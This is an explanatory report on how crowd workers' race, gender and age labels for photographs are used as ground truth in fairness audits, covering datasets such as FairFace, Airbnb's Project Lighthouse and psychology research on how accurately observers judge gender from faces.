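# Judging race, gender and age from photographs: accuracy, and the use of crowd labels in fairness audits

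## How crowd workers' demographic labels enter fairness audits

A fairness audit tests whether a system, such as a face classifier, search engine or marketplace, treats or serves demographic groups differently. The groups are usually defined by race, gender or age. The auditor needs to know what the system did with each person in the test and which group that person belongs to. The system's actions are often on record, but group membership is often missing because nobody has asked the people concerned.

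Many auditors get demographic labels by paying people to judge photographs. Most of these people are crowd workers, who do small online tasks through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, sometimes for about a cent each. They pick a race, a gender and an age band for the person in each picture. Auditors then use their answers as ground truth, the labels they treat as correct and compare other results against. Whether the answers should be treated as correct depends largely on how well people can judge strangers from photographs, which psychologists and sociologists studied long before software audits began.

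### What an audit computes

Take a website where freelancers sell their services. An auditor suspects that its search engine ranks Black sellers below others. She gathers 1,000 seller profiles, runs a set of searches and notes who turns up on the first page of results. With invented numbers, her findings might look like this:

| Group | Sellers | On the first page | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 | 50 | 20% |
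| Not Black | 750 | 225 | 30% |

The audit statistic compares the two rates. Here they differ by 10 percentage points, and their ratio is 0.67. A real audit would still compare the rates, but it would add a margin of error and probably some controls, such as the sellers' experience.

If the system under test is a classifier, the third column counts correct answers instead. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) introduced a dataset of 108,501 faces meant to balance seven racial groups, and used it to train a program that guesses gender, race and age. They measured how uneven the program's accuracy was by taking the logarithm of the ratio between accuracies for every pair of groups and reporting the largest result. A program whose accuracy ranges from 90% in one group to 99% in another scores log(0.99/0.90), about 0.095, while one that is equally accurate for every group scores zero. For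 the photographs from outside the dataset, crowd workers supplied both the racial group of each face and the "true" gender used to mark the program's guess right or wrong, so two columns of the table came from the same set of human judgements.

### Why the group column is empty

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found self-reported race or gender mostly in data from surveys and from services that ask at registration, such as a dataset of Bing users who gave their gender when they signed up. In these cases, the people collecting the data had planned from the start to ask.

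Demographic details are usually missing from the social media data that researchers can see. In *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) reviewed 91 studies that tried to fill this gap by predicting users' traits. An outside auditor has less to work with than the platform, because she sees only public profiles and has no practical way to question a thousand strangers. Demographic details are even harder to get for images collected in bulk from the web, since a face in someone else's holiday photograph comes with neither a name nor self-reported information.

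Fabris and colleagues accept that labels from outside observers may be the only way to test for certain biases. Their example is a study of the gender and skin tone of people in Google image search results for the names of professions. The researchers who ran it hired Mechanical Turk workers to label both.

### From photograph to label

Researchers first choose a sample of photographs to be labelled. Kärkkäinen and Joo drew 7,125 faces at random from a public collection of Flickr photographs and had them labelled. They used the labels to estimate each country's demographic mix, then sampled countries unevenly so that White faces wouldn't dominate. They accepted faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) studied the pictures of people in ImageNet, a very large collection used to train image-recognition programs. They took 100 random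 images from each of 139 categories, including "programmer" and "first lady", for a total of 13,900.

Next, researchers decide which answers workers can choose from. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census categories, treated Latino as a race, separated East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they had found very few examples, which left seven categories. Yang and colleagues offered male, female and "unsure" for gender, three categories for skin colour and four for age. Without an "unsure" option, a worker who cannot tell has to guess, and the guess cannot be distinguished from other answers in the data.

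The workers then label the pictures, usually with some check for carelessness. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) admitted only workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with 98% of them accepted. Its researchers also hid five test images in each batch of 50 and accepted the batch only if the worker got all five right. Yang and colleagues tested workers on prepared images, divided the number of labels that the worker and the answer key shared by the total number of different labels in the two sets, and excluded anyone who averaged below 0.5. Such checks catch people who click at random, but they don't add any information from the person in the photograph. In the captioning study, the "right" answers were the ones on which five earlier annotators, one of them an author, had agreed.

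The number of answers collected per picture varies a good deal. FairFace used three workers per face. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) collected five answers for each of eight attributes on 13,000 images. The resulting 520,000 judgements took about ten hours to collect and cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,240 in total. This low price largely explains why the method spread.

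A consensus label combines several workers' answers about an image into one, usually by majority vote. In FairFace, a label was accepted if two of three workers chose it. Yang and colleagues required agreement from at least two workers and at least half of all who had seen the image, and kept asking new workers until that happened. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the images, and four were enough for 97.3%.

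When all three workers labeling a face for the FairFace dataset disagreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent it to three more, and discarded it if those disagreed too. This removed faces that people find hard to classify from the dataset. Kärkkäinen and Joo also trained a program on the first round of labels, ran it on the same faces, and rechecked by hand wherever the program's output differed from the label.

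Finally, the auditor puts the consensus labels into the group column and computes the rates. The individual votes are usually no longer visible by then, so a seller whom all three workers called Black and a seller whom only two of the three called Black each count as one Black seller.

### How to count the errors

Suppose the auditor of the freelance site later asks all 1,000 sellers how they identify. She can then compare the workers' labels with the sellers' answers in a table called a confusion matrix. The numbers are again invented, and the row totals match those in the audit table.

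| | Identifies as Black | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Labelled not Black | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is how often the label matches the reference: 170 plus 720 out of 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity is the share of a group's members whom the workers label as members, here 170 of 200, or 85%. Specificity is the share of non-members whom they label as non-members, 720 of 800, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of people given a label who do belong to that group, 170 of 250, or 68%. (Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".)

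All four figures describe the same thousand labels but give very different impressions. Accuracy is 89%, yet nearly a third of the sellers the audit counts as Black don't identify as Black. A worker who labelled every seller "not Black" would still be 80% accurate. Cesare and colleagues warn that when one group is much larger than the rest, accuracy mostly reflects performance on that group, so it should be reported alongside other measures.

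Positive predictive value also falls as the group gets smaller, even when the workers' sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 100 of the 1,000 sellers identify as Black, workers with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity will label 175 sellers as Black: 85 of those 100, and 90 of the other 900 by mistake. Fewer than half of the sellers labeled Black would then identify as Black.

These figures can't be interpreted without knowing the reference they were measured against. The example uses self-identification; for age, the reference would normally be the date of birth. Most labelling projects have no such reference, so they can report only agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label, or kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. In one study that Cesare and colleagues reviewed, at least two of three Mechanical Turk workers chose the same race for 95.5% of 1,000 Twitter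 profile photographs. The researchers did not compare those answers with anything the account holders had said about themselves, so the 95.5% measures agreement rather than accuracy.

### How common the practice is

Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and documented the 226 datasets those articles used. They describe labelling by non-experts, often hired on crowdsourcing platforms, as "a common approach" where people's own answers are missing. The most popular dataset, Adult, instead comes from a 1994 US census survey in which people answered for themselves, and 118 of the articles used it. Observers' labels matter most in image datasets such as CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that a labelling company marked for gender, skin tone and age, which 16 of the articles used.

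In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined 92 databases of face images and found 33 that labelled people image by image. All 33 included gender labels, and 15 included race labels. The makers explained how the gender labels were assigned for only four of the 33 databases, and how the race labels were assigned for six of the 15, so the exact share that came from crowd workers is unknown. The methods they described ranged from using three workers, who all had to agree, to using twelve workers per face.

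Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023) graded 60 datasets in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*. They gave labels a score of 1 if the people pictured had supplied them, 0.67 if a classifier had assigned them, and 0.33 if outside annotators had judged them from the image.

Recent datasets and audits still use demographic labels assigned by annotators. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark for testing whether image classifiers stay fair across photographs and other kinds of image, used 66 trained, paid annotators, with at least three per image and a majority vote to decide each label. The ethnicity and sex labels in *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) come from a single person. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), an audit of image models that pick out a person from a written description, used FairFace and also PHASE, a set of 4,317 photographs in which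 annotators had assigned people a race and gender by appearance. By contrast, a 2025 dataset called FHIBE holds more self-reported information about its subjects than the 27 earlier datasets its makers compared it with, according to Nature Asia, though they found it difficult and expensive to build.

Authors have become more careful with their wording, though the wording does not affect the calculation. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* states that its labels do not record how the people shown identify themselves. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) uses "black-annotated" instead of "Black" throughout, as a reminder that the FairFace labels came from annotators.

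### The argument for treating the labels as true

Auditors seldom write out why a stranger's guess should stand in for the fact. Put together from what they do, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The label refers to what the audit needs to know about each person.
2. Observers can recover that from a picture.
3. Combining several annotators removes most of the error.
4. The error that remains does not change the audit's conclusion.

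If all four hold, an audit on crowd labels reaches the conclusion it would have reached with the correct ones.

Parts of this argument do appear in published papers. The captioning study used skin colour in place of race and acknowledged that this would miss differences tied to racial identity, which is a reason to doubt premise 1. An auditor has to decide which category could have affected a search ranking, the one a person gives when asked (self-identified) or the one an observer assigns to her (perceived). Kärkkäinen and Joo relied on premise 2 when they wrote that Latino is a race that "can be judged from the facial appearance", and on premise 3 when they took two matching answers out of three as ground truth. Yang and colleagues came close to premise 4 when they held that the labels gave an approximate demographic breakdown even though individual labels might be wrong. They declined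 to publish the individual labels because a mistake could distress the person photographed.

Each premise needs different evidence. What a label refers to is partly a question of definition, which more labelling can't answer. Testing premise 2 requires photographs of people whose identity or birth date is known, shown to observers who don't know it. Testing premise 3 requires comparing single annotators and their combined vote against the same reference. Testing premise 4 requires running the audit twice. In the freelance example, 80 of the 250 sellers in the "Black" row belong in the other row, and 30 sellers who belong in the "Black" row are missing from it. We can't tell from the confusion matrix alone whether the true gap in search ranking is wider than 10 points, narrower or absent, because that depends on which sellers the workers mislabelled.

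## Self-identified, perceived and measured: what a demographic label refers to

The first premise is that a label refers to what the audit needs to know about each person. An auditor can't check this without knowing what the label refers to, and sometimes nobody knows. In 2016, in the field's most famous audit, the American newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The reporters took each defendant's race from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked one of the journalists how the office had classified people, and he did not know. Police records may rest on what the person said, on other state records or on an officer's visual judgement,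 so the race labels in the audit could refer to any of these.

### Race

Roth (2016) argues in *The multiple dimensions of race* that researchers use "race" for several correlated but distinct variables, and that the choice among them can change how much inequality a study finds.

A woman born in New York to Dominican parents might have her race described in six ways. When an interviewer asks her an open question, she says she is Dominican, which is her racial identity. On a form with fixed boxes, she ticks "Black" and "Hispanic", which is her racial self-classification. Strangers on the subway take her for Black, which Roth calls observed race and auditors more often call perceived race. She thinks they take her for Latina, which is her reflected race. Her medium-brown skin and curly hair are part of her phenotype, or visible features, and her ancestry traces back to West Africa and Spain.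 All these descriptions are true at once, but a spreadsheet with one column for race can record only one of them.

Hanna and colleagues reproduce a table in which Roth matches dimensions of race to the outcomes they are suited to studying. Racial identity suits research on voting and social networks, while self-classification suits research on population change and rates of disease. Observed race suits research on discrimination. Judgements from appearance alone are suited to studying racial profiling and discrimination in public places. Judgements after some interaction, when the observer has also picked up an accent or a surname, are suited to studying discrimination at work and in housing. A crowd worker's label for a photograph records observed race, judged only from appearance in a single picture.

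Skin tone is part of phenotype and varies a great deal within any racial category. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, cite evidence that among people identified as Black, schools and the criminal justice system treat those with lighter skin better. An audit that records only "Black" would miss that difference. Ancestry is even further from what a photograph shows. Hanna and colleagues leave it out of their version of the table because geneticists and sociologists have criticised the use of "race" for genetic ancestry.

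Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, tested how much the choice of race measure matters, using a US survey that began following 12,686 young people in 1979. The survey has four measures of race: a variable compiled at a screening interview in 1978, respondents' own answers in 1979 and in 2002, and interviewers' classifications over 17 years of the survey. Williams-Baron and Saperstein coded these in 29 ways and compared how well each version explained wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, for women and men separately. No version was best in every comparison, and the screening variable, which earlier studies had used very widely, was never the best. That variable combined observation with the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames, and it counted people of Filipino descent as Hispanic.

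In an analysis that combined several measures, the interviewers' classifications were important to include. This is good evidence that how others see a person matters for her life, in addition to how she describes herself. *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012) had already found more complex patterns of advantage by using both kinds of measure. The interviewer result is weaker evidence for crowd labels, because the interviewers had talked to the people they classified.

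### Gender and age

Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither. Gender expression is how a person presents themselves through clothes, hair, voice and manner. Recorded sex is the entry on a birth certificate, passport or medical file, which usually comes from what someone wrote down at birth. Perceived gender is the gender an observer assigns to a person.

For most people all four coincide, so auditors rarely say which they mean. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, describes the traditional Western view that treats them as one: gender follows from sex, there are two genders, nobody changes from one to the other, and the body shows which one a person is. Transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, don't fit this view. Keyes also cites sociological research showing that people judge gender in daily life by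 posture, dress and voice, and afterwards justify the judgement by pointing to bodily features. A cropped profile photograph removes voice, posture and most of the dress, so the worker judges mainly from a face and some hair.

Age can mean chronological age, which is the time since birth, or apparent age, which is the average age that observers assign to a picture. The two are easy to confuse because both are in years. If crowd workers give a photograph of a 52-year-old man an average age of 44, their figure is eight years too low as an estimate of his chronological age. It is correct by definition as a measure of his apparent age, at least for observers like those workers. A recruiter who passes over older-looking applicants reacts to apparent age, but the US federal law against age discrimination protects workers whose chronological age is 40 or over.

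### Choosing the target

Which of these labels an audit needs depends on how the unfairness is thought to arise. Suppose the freelance site's search engine learns from clients' clicks, and clients see each seller's photograph before they click. If clients avoid sellers they take to be Black, the search engine will learn to rank those sellers lower, so the auditor needs the race that clients perceive. A seller who identifies as Black but whom clients take for white escapes this penalty, and counting her as Black makes the penalty look smaller than it is. Self-identified race, often treated as the gold standard, is therefore a worse label than perceived race for this audit.

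The auditor needs sellers' self-identified race if she wants to know whether Black freelancers as a community earn less from the site than others do, or whether the site has as many Black sellers as she would expect from the local population. The US census switched in 1960 from having interviewers classify people to asking people to classify themselves, so a count of sellers who look Black doesn't measure the same thing as the census figure.

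The site might also use face-matching software to check new sellers against their identity documents. The software has no access to anyone's identity or family history, so if it fails more often for some sellers, the cause is probably something in the image, such as skin tone, a head covering or poor lighting. Visible features are therefore the right thing for an audit to measure. Hanna and colleagues credit Joy Buolamwini, whose *Gender Shades* audit grouped faces by skin type, with moving computer vision audits toward visible features. They point out that she and her colleagues did not rethink gender in the same way.

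| What the audit asks | Target | What would settle a doubtful label |
|---|---|---|
| Do people who see the photo treat some groups worse? | Perceived race, gender or age | The judgements of those same people |
| Does a community or legal class have worse outcomes? | Self-identified race or gender; date of birth | The person's own answer, or a document |
| Does an image system make more errors on some faces? | Visible features, such as skin tone | A measurement of the image or the person |

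Crowd workers label perceived race, gender and age, so their labels are best suited to audits of how people react to a photo. Even in those audits, the workers' perceptions are a substitute for those of the employers, landlords or customers who made the decisions.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

After guests described hosts turning them away because of the colour of their skin, Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 with the civil rights organisation Color Of Change to measure the disparities. The project uses perceived race because, as Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, discrimination generally results from one person's perception of another. Airbnb tells its users that this holds "regardless of whether that perception is accurate".

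The procedure starts with a table of US guests showing how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. An unusual pair of counts could identify someone, so the software blurs the counts until every pair belongs to several guests (the paper recommends at least five). For example, if one guest has one acceptance and one rejection, and another has one acceptance and two rejections, the software might list both as having one acceptance and 1.5 rejections. It drops guests whose counts are too unusual to blur this way.

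Airbnb puts the guests' first names and links to their profile photos in a second file, under random numbers, and encrypts it so that only an outside research partner can open it. At the partner, a US-based labeler looks at each name and photo and picks a race for the most prominent person in the picture. The labeler may not use algorithms or rulers. The partner returns the labels under the same random numbers, and Airbnb joins them to the blurred counts. By then, Airbnb has discarded the list that connects the numbers to accounts.

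The software also introduces some errors deliberately. If every guest with a certain set of counts had the label "white", anyone who knew a guest's counts would know her label too, so the software changes a label at random in any group where all the labels are the same. In most simulations with groups of five or more, fewer than 1% of guests were in such a group.

The company reports a booking success rate, the share of attempts that end in a confirmed reservation after the guest clicks "Reserve". These are the percentages in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024):

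| Guests perceived as | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| Black | 91.4 | 94.8 |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4 | 95.8 |
| White | 94.1 | 96.2 |
| Other or unknown | 93.2 | 95.8 |

When Airbnb first published the 2021 rates, from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, it gave 94.4% for Latino guests. That figure is probably a mistake, because it is 3.0 points above the rate for Black guests, and Airbnb described the 2.7-point gap between Black and white guests as the widest in the same announcement.

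That gap had shrunk to 1.4 points by 2023, and Airbnb describes it as nearly cut in half. The relative disadvantage in failed bookings fell much less. In 2021, guests perceived as Black failed to get a booking 8.6% of the time, against 5.9% for guests perceived as white, which is 1.46 times as often. By 2023, failures had become rarer for both groups, at 5.2% and 3.8%, but were still 1.37 times as common for guests perceived as Black.

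The partner's perceptions may not match the hosts'. The partner sees a guest's first name and photo, but since 2018 hosts have seen the photo only after accepting the reservation. If a Black guest is named Emily, the partner may label her Black from the photo while the host, seeing only her name, assumes she is white. According to Airbnb, hiding the photos reduced the gap between Black and white guests by less than half a percentage point, which was about a fifth of the gap at the time. Either most of the gap never depended on hosts seeing faces, or hosts could still infer race from names and other clues.

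Most reservations go through Instant Book, which confirms a guest automatically if she meets the host's conditions. Groups that use Instant Book at different rates can therefore have different success rates even if no host treats anyone differently at the point of booking. For illustration, suppose that hosts accept 80% of requests from every group and Instant Book always succeeds. A group that uses Instant Book for 70% of its booking attempts will have a success rate of 94%, and a group that uses it for 60% will have a rate of 92%.

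Guests without reviews also book successfully less often, and Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino have fewer reviews. Past discrimination may well explain this gap, and perceived race would still be a sensible label for detecting that discrimination. But the perceptions that led to it would be those of earlier hosts, some of whom had met the guest in person.

The technical paper doesn't establish how well the partner's labels match the hosts' perceptions. Basu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings to find out whether anonymised data could still reveal a change in the gap between groups' acceptance rates. Anonymising raised the smallest detectable change by up to 20%, depending on the settings, though larger samples could compensate. In one set of runs, it also made the estimated change too small, by 3.4% when records were anonymised in groups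 of five and by 11.3% in groups of 100. But no one judges race in the simulation. It assigns each guest to a group at random and uses that group both as her label and to determine her chance of acceptance, so it assumes that the partner and the hosts always perceive her race the same way.

Basu and colleagues mention, as future work, a way to measure how the "accuracy of perception" changes if they alter the photos, remove the first name or use several perceivers. For an audit of discrimination, accuracy would have to mean agreement with the race hosts perceive. Airbnb could test this by showing a sample of hosts what they would see when making a decision, asking which race they would assume, and comparing their answers with the partner's.

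### People who don't fit one column

A user with a Black mother and a white father may describe himself as biracial, while most strangers take him for Black. "Black" is the right label for him in Project Lighthouse but the wrong one in a study of how multiracial people fare. For an audit of a face detector, his skin tone and the lighting matter instead. The perception of him as Black also has a legal history. According to Benthall and Haynes, the 1930 census consolidated the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Black. The census has let people mark more than one race since 2000, but none of FairFace's seven categories is for people of mixed race.

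A "biracial" box would help only partly. Meyers, Gaither and colleagues (2022) treat identity as a matter of degree, comparing how strong biracial people say their racial identity is with how strong observers think it is. Williams-Baron and Saperstein found that putting everyone who reported several races into a single "two or more" group rarely best explained the outcomes they studied. Perceived race is also a matter of degree. If seven hosts in ten would see this user as Black and three would not, that proportion describes his situation better than either label.

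A transgender woman's gender identity is female. Her passport may list her as male or female, depending on where she lives and whether she has changed it, and strangers may see her as a woman or a man, or be unsure. In an audit of how clients choose freelancers by photograph, her perceived gender matters, but the label "male" or "female" may not explain why a client rejected her. He may have done so because he thought she was transgender, which a crowd worker limited to those two labels can't record. An "unsure" option, which Yang and colleagues offered for ImageNet, lets the worker record uncertainty but not the reason for it.

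When an audit tests whether software calls a woman a man, her self-identified gender is the natural reference, because being called a man is the harm at issue. If crowd workers supply the "true" gender, as they did in FairFace's tests, and both they and the software take her for a man, the audit counts the software as correct.

A person in an AI-generated image or video has no self-identified race or gender, but the prompt may specify both. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's video generator for faces from different groups, such as an "African American Woman", on a grey background, with 30 videos for each group. They then asked for videos of software engineers, housekeepers and other workers without naming any race or gender, and used an image-recognition model to calculate which group's videos these resembled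 more. Where the calculation found a significant bias, human annotators agreed on its direction.

A label here could refer to the group named in the prompt or the group viewers perceive. These differ if the generator ignores the instruction, and if the prompt names no group, the label can only be based on the picture. Perception is then the best available target, since a stereotyped video affects its audience through what they see. The same reasoning applies to a seller on the freelance site who uses a generated face as her profile picture. Clients respond to the face, so an audit of their behaviour should include its perceived race. The seller's own identity may have no connection with the picture.

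### The objection to labelling from appearance

Some researchers object that labeling photographs by demographic group treats a social category as a visible fact. Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of individuals, when institutions and history made the categories and keep changing them. Studying faces cannot reveal the boundaries between these categories. Benthall and Haynes recount that in 1923 the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to a man from Punjab on the ground that, though Caucasian, he was not white. People who work with a dataset of faces sorted by race can easily forget that people made the categories. They may also attribute a disparity to race itself when the cause is how institutions treat people.

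Keyes makes a similar argument about gender, based on 58 papers on gender-recognition software published between 1995 and 2017. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers that dealt specifically with gender, more than 80% treated it as purely a matter of the body. Keyes was writing about software, but researchers who ask crowd workers to choose between two genders for a face also assume that gender is binary and that a face reveals it.

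One argument for recording perceived race is that discrimination works through appearance. A host may turn away a guest because she looks Black, without asking how she identifies, and an auditor can't measure this without recording how people look. Critics of perceived labels accept much of this argument. Hanna and colleagues recommend observed race for studying discrimination, and warn that a measure unrelated to the process under study can hide part of a disparity. Benthall and Haynes describe a dilemma in which designers who ignore race let their systems reproduce existing inequality, but using racial categories helps to perpetuate them.

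The first premise can therefore hold when an audit examines how viewers treat the people in photos, provided that the annotators see what the viewers saw and judge as they did. The reply doesn't support using crowd labels to audit a community's outcomes or software that misgenders people, because the reference in those audits is the person's own answer.

Benthall and Haynes propose resolving the dilemma with software that looks for groups that live apart or move in separate social circles. Designers would then equalise treatment between those groups without using racial labels. Hanna and colleagues answer that people will read such groups as races anyway. Facebook's experience, which Benthall and Haynes describe, suggests that Hanna and colleagues are right. The company let advertisers target users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts those users engaged with,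 and insisted that this was different from race. ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to keep Black, Hispanic and Asian users from seeing housing ads.

Benthall and Haynes make an easier suggestion, which is to store every racial label with a note of who assigned it, when and under what circumstances. They regard a label as the record of "a particular event at a time, place, and context". In an audit file, "Black" would become "Black, according to one US-based annotator who saw a first name and a profile photo in 2021". A reader could then tell that the guest was not asked, and that a host who saw only her name might have answered differently.

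## How accurately observers judge gender from a photograph

Most people can tell a man's face from a woman's at a glance, and psychologists have studied how for decades. Their experiments are the best evidence for the second premise, that observers can recover a person's category from a picture. They strongly support it for gender when the people pictured are cisgender adults, whose gender identity matches the sex on their birth certificate. The psychologists usually wrote "sex" rather than "gender" and checked answers against the recorded sex of the people in the photographs.

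### Adult faces without hair or make-up

Hair is such a strong cue to sex that researchers hide it. In *What's the difference between men and women?*, Burton, Bruce and Dench (1993) showed people photographs of adults wearing swimming caps, and the viewers judged sex correctly 96% of the time. The researchers then measured 91 male and 88 female faces from the front and the side to find a formula that could match this accuracy. Twelve distances on the front view classified 85% of the faces correctly, as did six distances in three dimensions. Reaching 94% took 16 measurements of both kinds. Even then, the faces that were hard to classify with the formula were often not the ones that viewers found hard, so people were probably using information that the measurements missed.

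Some of the cues the measurements missed are on the surface of the face, such as the eyebrows and the texture of the skin. In *Sex discrimination*, Bruce, Burton and colleagues (1993) compared photographs of people with their hair hidden and their eyes closed with laser scans of heads, which keep the shape of a face but lose these surface cues. Viewers were nearly perfect on the photographs and considerably worse on the scans, though they still did quite well when they saw a scan at a three-quarter angle, which shows the shape best. On average, men have a more protruding nose and brow and a more prominent chin and jaw, and altering the noses and chins of the scanned heads changed how masculine they looked. *The role of pigmentation in face perception* reports that viewers also use the contrast in colouring between the eyes and lips and the rest of the face, which is greater in women than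 in men.

Turning the photographs upside down also made viewers less accurate. An upside-down face has all the same features, so people must rely partly on how the features fit together.

A profile picture usually shows hair and clothes, which should make the task easier than in these experiments. In a 2020 online survey, described below, 802 respondents labelled cisgender men correctly 99% of the time and cisgender women 99.4% of the time. But profile pictures can be small, dark or blurred, and the smallest faces in FairFace may show little of the eyebrows and skin. The results from the laser scans suggest that losing those cues reduces accuracy somewhat, though hair would partly compensate.

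### Children's faces and the habit of answering "male"

Many of the differences between men's and women's faces are much smaller in children. For *Recognition and Sex Categorization of Adults' and Children's Faces* (2000), Wild, Barrett and colleagues photographed 20 children aged 7 to 10 and 20 adults in their twenties, all White. They asked everyone to take off glasses, wipe off heavy make-up and keep a neutral expression, then cropped out clothing and most of the hair. Twenty university students each judged ten adults and ten children, with no time limit.

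The students had an A′ ("A-prime") score of 1.0 on the adults and 0.77 on the children. A′ corrects for a person's habit of favouring one answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. By the formula in the paper, someone who favours neither answer would score 0.77 by getting about 68% of the faces right.

The students were biased towards answering "male". Someone who recognises 84% of the boys but only half of the girls also scores about 0.77, and observers in the experiment mistook girls for boys more often than boys for girls. The bias was stronger for children's faces than for adults'. Across the whole experiment, which also tested two classes of schoolchildren as observers, only one participant was biased towards "female".

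One possible explanation is that people treat a face without long hair as male when the form makes them choose. *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman* tested this with drawings of adult figures that had no gender cues, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Participants seldom chose that answer and still called the figures male more often than female. Adding an "unsure" button to a labelling form won't necessarily remove the bias, because many labellers don't feel unsure.

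Parents usually choose hairstyles and clothes that signal a child's sex, so crowd workers would probably do better on ordinary snapshots of children than the students did on cropped faces. Few children appear on a freelance site, so errors in judging them matter little in an audit of one, but image search results and holiday photographs may include many.

### How race affects the judgement

People tell men from women more accurately when the faces are of their own race, just as they recognise those faces better. In *An Other-Race Effect for Categorizing Faces by Sex*, O'Toole, Peterson and Deffenbacher (1996) showed observers faces for a fraction of a second. White observers judged the sex of White faces more accurately than Asian observers did, and Asian observers were more accurate with Japanese faces. Women were considerably more accurate than men in both groups. The own-race effect is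 a general loss of accuracy with other-race faces, and it doesn't predict which sex observers will mistake for the other.

Crowd workers can look at a photograph for as long as they like, so the loss of accuracy is probably smaller in an audit. O'Toole's observers also knew the race of the faces before they saw them, a limitation Gaetano points out in *Evidence for the dynamic human ability to judge another's sex* (2019). He ran a similar test with photographs of hands. When 80 people had a full second to look, most groups still did better with hands of their own race, but Asian women did equally well with hands of both races.

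Racial stereotypes make observers more likely to judge a Black face male and an Asian face female. In *Race is Gendered*, Johnson, Freeman and Pauker (2012) generated 22 androgynous faces on a computer and made five versions of each, ranging from Black through White to Asian. They asked 77 students to label every version male or female. Their regression implies that students answered "female" for about 25% of the faces at the Black end of the range, 34% of the White faces and 44% of the faces at the Asian end.

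With faces that were clearly male or female, the effect showed up mainly as hesitation. Students in a second experiment answered by moving a cursor to one of two boxes. For Black women and Asian men, they took longer and the cursor drifted further towards the wrong box before reaching the right one. They took about a quarter of a second longer for women's faces at the Black end of the range than for those at the Asian end. *The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes* found a similar delay for real photographs of Black women.

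A slow answer can still be correct, and Johnson and colleagues left wrong answers out of their main analysis of speed. They cite earlier work in which observers rarely misjudged sex, but did so most often for Black women. The likely errors are therefore Black women labelled as men and Asian men labelled as women, though both should be uncommon for cisgender adults in clear photographs.

To look for the cause, Johnson and colleagues used face-modelling software to score photographs from −40 (very masculine in shape) to +40 (very feminine). Black men averaged about −9, White men −1 and Asian men −2, while women's scores did not differ reliably by race. After adjusting for face shape, race no longer affected how quickly students recognised men, but it still affected how quickly they recognised women. The effect was stronger among students who more readily linked Black faces with masculine words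 and Asian faces with feminine ones. The hesitation over Black women therefore seems to come at least partly from the observer, so sharper photographs would not eliminate it.

### Transgender and nonbinary people

The classic experiments scored observers' answers against the recorded sex of the people photographed. For cisgender people, recorded sex matches gender identity, so a high score can't show which of the two observers are detecting. Facial cues such as a heavy brow or a prominent jaw come from physical development. An observer who reads them well will judge most cisgender people correctly, but may for the same reason mistake a transgender woman for a man.

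*Facial Feminization Surgery Changes Perception of Patient Gender* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens in one group. The 802 respondents to its online survey, mentioned above, had to answer "male" or "female" for photographs of cisgender men, cisgender women, and transgender women before and after facial feminization surgery.

| People photographed | Labelled in line with their gender |
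|---|---|
| Cisgender men | 99.0% |
| Cisgender women | 99.4% |
| Transgender women before facial surgery | 57.3% |
| Transgender women after facial surgery | 94.3% |

Before surgery, respondents answered "male" 43% of the time, despite the patients' hormone treatment, make-up and hairstyles. The same kind of observer, using the same form, was almost always right about one group but right only 57% of the time about these patients. That figure is not a good estimate for transgender women in general, because people who seek this operation may well be those whom strangers misread most often. The survey did not cover transgender men.

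Observers' judgments also depend on what they know about the person. In *Inclusive gender cognition* (2022), Glazier gave people identical faces with different descriptions, and they misgendered a face more often when the description called the person transgender. A worker who reads "trans woman" in a profile could therefore be more likely to label the person's gender incorrectly, even though the profile states it.

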